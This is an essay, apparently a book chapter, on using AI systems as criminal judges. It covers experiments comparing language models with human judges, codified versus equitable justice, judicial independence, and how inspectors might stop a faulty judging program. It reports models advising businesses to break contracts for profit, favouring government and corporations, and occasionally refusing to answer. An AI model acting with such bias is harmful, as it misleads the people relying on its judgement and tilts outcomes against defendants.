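Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. The opposite was true of the federal judges, while law students behaved like the model. Posner and Saran tried different prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge, but none worked.

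GPT-4o is now an old model, but Posner described a similar pattern in a later experiment. Human judges and AI models had to decide which state's law applied to a dispute. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, while the models applied the rules correctly every time. Posner doesn't take this as proof that the models are better judges, and he asked his audience whether they would want law students on the bench. He thinks the models have learned the "official story" of law from published opinions, which leave out much of what influences judges.

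Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, found that instructions can greatly change a model's behaviour, but not in a very helpful way. They compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the legal rule against the justice of the case. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models told to do justice ignored the law. Asking the models to consider sympathy for a party, or to predict what a judge would do, made them only somewhat less rigid.

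How much discretion a language model should have therefore depends partly on what one expects of judges. Someone who thinks the federal judges were wrong to let sympathy affect a legal question will prefer the model. But the English magistrates who gave discharges to elderly drivers with dementia or Parkinson's disease also responded to sympathetic defendants, and the law allowed them to. A legislature could reasonably let a rigid program apply fixed penalties but not decide sentences that depend on mercy.

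Katz and Zamir's result also matters for independence. A minister who tells human judges to "do justice" will probably have little effect on their decisions, but a single line in a program's instructions might change how it decides every case in the country. The choice of model can matter as much. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports that, in an experiment on contract advice, GPT-5 always recommended breaking a contract for a more profitable deal in the basic scenario, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so only 3.9% of the time. The experiment concerned advice to businesses, not criminal verdicts, but if models differ anywhere near as much on sentencing, an official who picks the supplier will exercise more discretion than the program does.

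A program may also favour one side without anyone intending it. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared 26 models with people on 25 questions about whether conduct was legally "reasonable". The models' answers mostly matched people's, but they varied less and tended to favour the government and corporations more. In a prosecution the government is one of the parties, so even a slight tendency to favour it would be a serious fault in a criminal judge.

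*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that prestige influenced the models less than it influences people, but that the models showed a stronger bias towards rating victims as morally good. Results also differed between models and between runs of the same model, and some models occasionally refused to answer. A refusal is harmless in an advisory tool, but if an automated judge refused, a human would have to take the case.

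### Codified justice

In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, Re and Solow-Niederman (2019) expect software to change what people want from courts. As a review in Jotwell explains, they contrast "equitable justice", in which a judge looks at the individual case and uses her discretion within recognised limits, with "codified justice", in which officials routinely apply standard procedures to the facts. They predict that AI will encourage a move towards codified justice and then benefit from it, with some of the largest effects in criminal law, where people often value moral judgement most.

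In many countries, for example, a person who takes something without paying is guilty of theft only if she acted dishonestly. Software can check whether the till recorded a payment, but dishonesty is much harder to assess. A legislature that wanted to save money could redefine the offence as leaving a shop without paying. A father who forgot the bottle of shampoo under his pushchair would then be guilty. The program would work very well under the new definition, and its success would be a reason to simplify the next offence.

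Re and Solow-Niederman acknowledge that codified justice existed long before AI, and point to precedents in American federal sentencing. It also has advantages for defendants who would otherwise have faced a harsh judge. But they worry that AI makes the shift toward codified justice easy to miss. Mercy could disappear without anyone voting to abolish it if the courts slowly stop handling the kinds of cases that call for it. They also fear that the legal system will become harder to understand and that people will feel alienated from it.

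They consider dividing the work between humans and machines, but their most promising proposal is for government to play a larger part in shaping the market for judicial AI. That could prevent a few companies from setting the terms. In criminal cases, however, it would also give the prosecution more influence over what kind of automated judge gets built, so the government's role would have to stop well short of choosing the software.

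### From legitimacy to dependence

Michaels and Winter both fear that automated judges would upset the balance between courts and government, but they disagree about how.

According to Winter, Michaels thinks the separation of powers needs a community of judges, lawyers and law professors who pay attention to the law. If software replaced human judges, that community would shrink. Fewer people would notice when officials abused their authority, and lawyers would have little reason to write good arguments if arguments could no longer affect the result.

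Winter replies that people now spend a great deal of time on unusual cases with little long-term importance, and might turn to more useful debates, such as how many defendants a bail law should jail. That may be true of the general public, but Washington's faulty release dates came to light because a family did the calculation for one prisoner, and Robodebt had critics who understood it because tribunal members were reading individual files. Debates about general policy wouldn't have replaced that scrutiny of individual cases. There is much less reason for Michaels's fear if most cases stay with human judges, since the lawyers would still have plenty to do.

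Winter's own argument concerns software that matches or surpasses human judges at everything relevant to judging. He expects the following chain of effects:

1. The software replaces more and more human judges.
2. The courts lose democratic legitimacy, meaning public acceptance of their right to decide.
3. Legislatures write more specific rules and leave the software less discretion.
4. The courts lose power.
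5. The legislature gains it.
6. The software becomes less and less independent.

Winter asserts the loss of legitimacy more than he argues for it. As he says himself, human judges often have little democratic accountability, and people accept them anyway. Legitimacy would probably depend heavily on how a country introduced automated judges. Volokh's constitutional amendment would need broad support and might give software as good a claim to authority as many judges have. Software would have no such claim if a ministry quietly expanded its use from train fares to burglary, especially after a scandal.

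Winter openly assumes that legislatures would write narrower laws in response to courts weakened by a loss of legitimacy. But legislatures also restrict judges without such a loss. In England, Parliament removed nearly all discretion from automatic conviction before the software had decided any cases. Narrow laws may therefore come first and make automation acceptable, the reverse of the order Winter assumes.

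Less discretion means less power almost by definition, but only in one of the five parts of power. A program that imposes fixed fines might decide ten times as many cases as the magistrates it replaced, and faster. The legislature also would not necessarily gain the power the courts lost. In Robodebt, the officials who turned the law into software gained power at the expense of both the tribunal and parliament.

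Narrow laws don't make a judge dependent. A magistrate who has to impose a fixed fine is still independent if no minister can tell her whom to convict. Software becomes dependent when somebody can change it because they dislike its results. Winter cites work suggesting that judicial independence in China may have increased partly because of AI, though the alerts reportedly sent to Chinese judges' supervisors suggest the opposite.

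Winter has a better explanation of why that might happen. He expects people to blame the legislature for an automated judge's unpopular decisions, either for writing a bad law or for using a biased program. Politicians who sincerely support independent courts would then face pressure to change the software. They can say that a human judge's decision was hers and that they have no right to interfere, but they could hardly say this about a program they had chosen. This danger exists without any earlier loss of legitimacy, even with the simple software available now. Winter calls the outcome highly uncertain, which seems right, but his argument is more convincing if it starts with the public blaming the legislature.

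### Stopping errors without controlling judgments

An inspector with the power to correct the program could use it to influence the program's judgments, and other forms of control carry the same danger. Weakening a control protects the program's independence but leaves errors uncorrected for longer.

Suppose a program decides 2,000 theft cases a week, and a fault makes it get 40 of them (2%) wrong. If inspectors can stop the program within a week of finding the fault, it gets up to 40 more cases wrong. If they first have to prove the fault at a full hearing twelve weeks later, it gets 480 more wrong. But inspectors who can stop the program within a week can also do so on a weak suspicion, or because a minister has complained about acquittals.

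| Control | How long a shared error may last | Who gains influence over judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearing on request | Until someone compares the rehearings with the program's decisions | Hardly anyone |
| Licensing, with a power to suspend | Days or weeks after inspectors notice it | The inspectors and whoever appoints them |
| Approval of every decision | Until judges see the pattern across many files | Whoever sets the judges' workload |
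| Free changes by the owner | Hours, if the owner wants to correct it | The owner |

A legislature could forbid anyone to replace a program for five years, much as job security protects human judges from removal. But a program of coded rules would then repeat any mistake until the five years ended.

It is safer to make the program easy to stop and hard to change. An inspector who stops it sends the cases to human judges but doesn't choose how they decide. She could misuse this power only if she had good reason to expect the human judges' decisions to suit her better than the program's. Someone who chooses the next version has far more influence, because he can test it beforehand to see what it will decide. A law could therefore let inspectors suspend a program on reasonable suspicion but require published tests, and a chance for defence lawyers to object, before a new version takes over.

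The drawback is that repairs take longer and human judges have to hear the cases in the meantime. Courts can manage this for minor thefts, such as a stolen pack of nappies, but might not be able to for burglary trials. Officials would therefore be most reluctant to stop the program where a wrong decision does the most harm.
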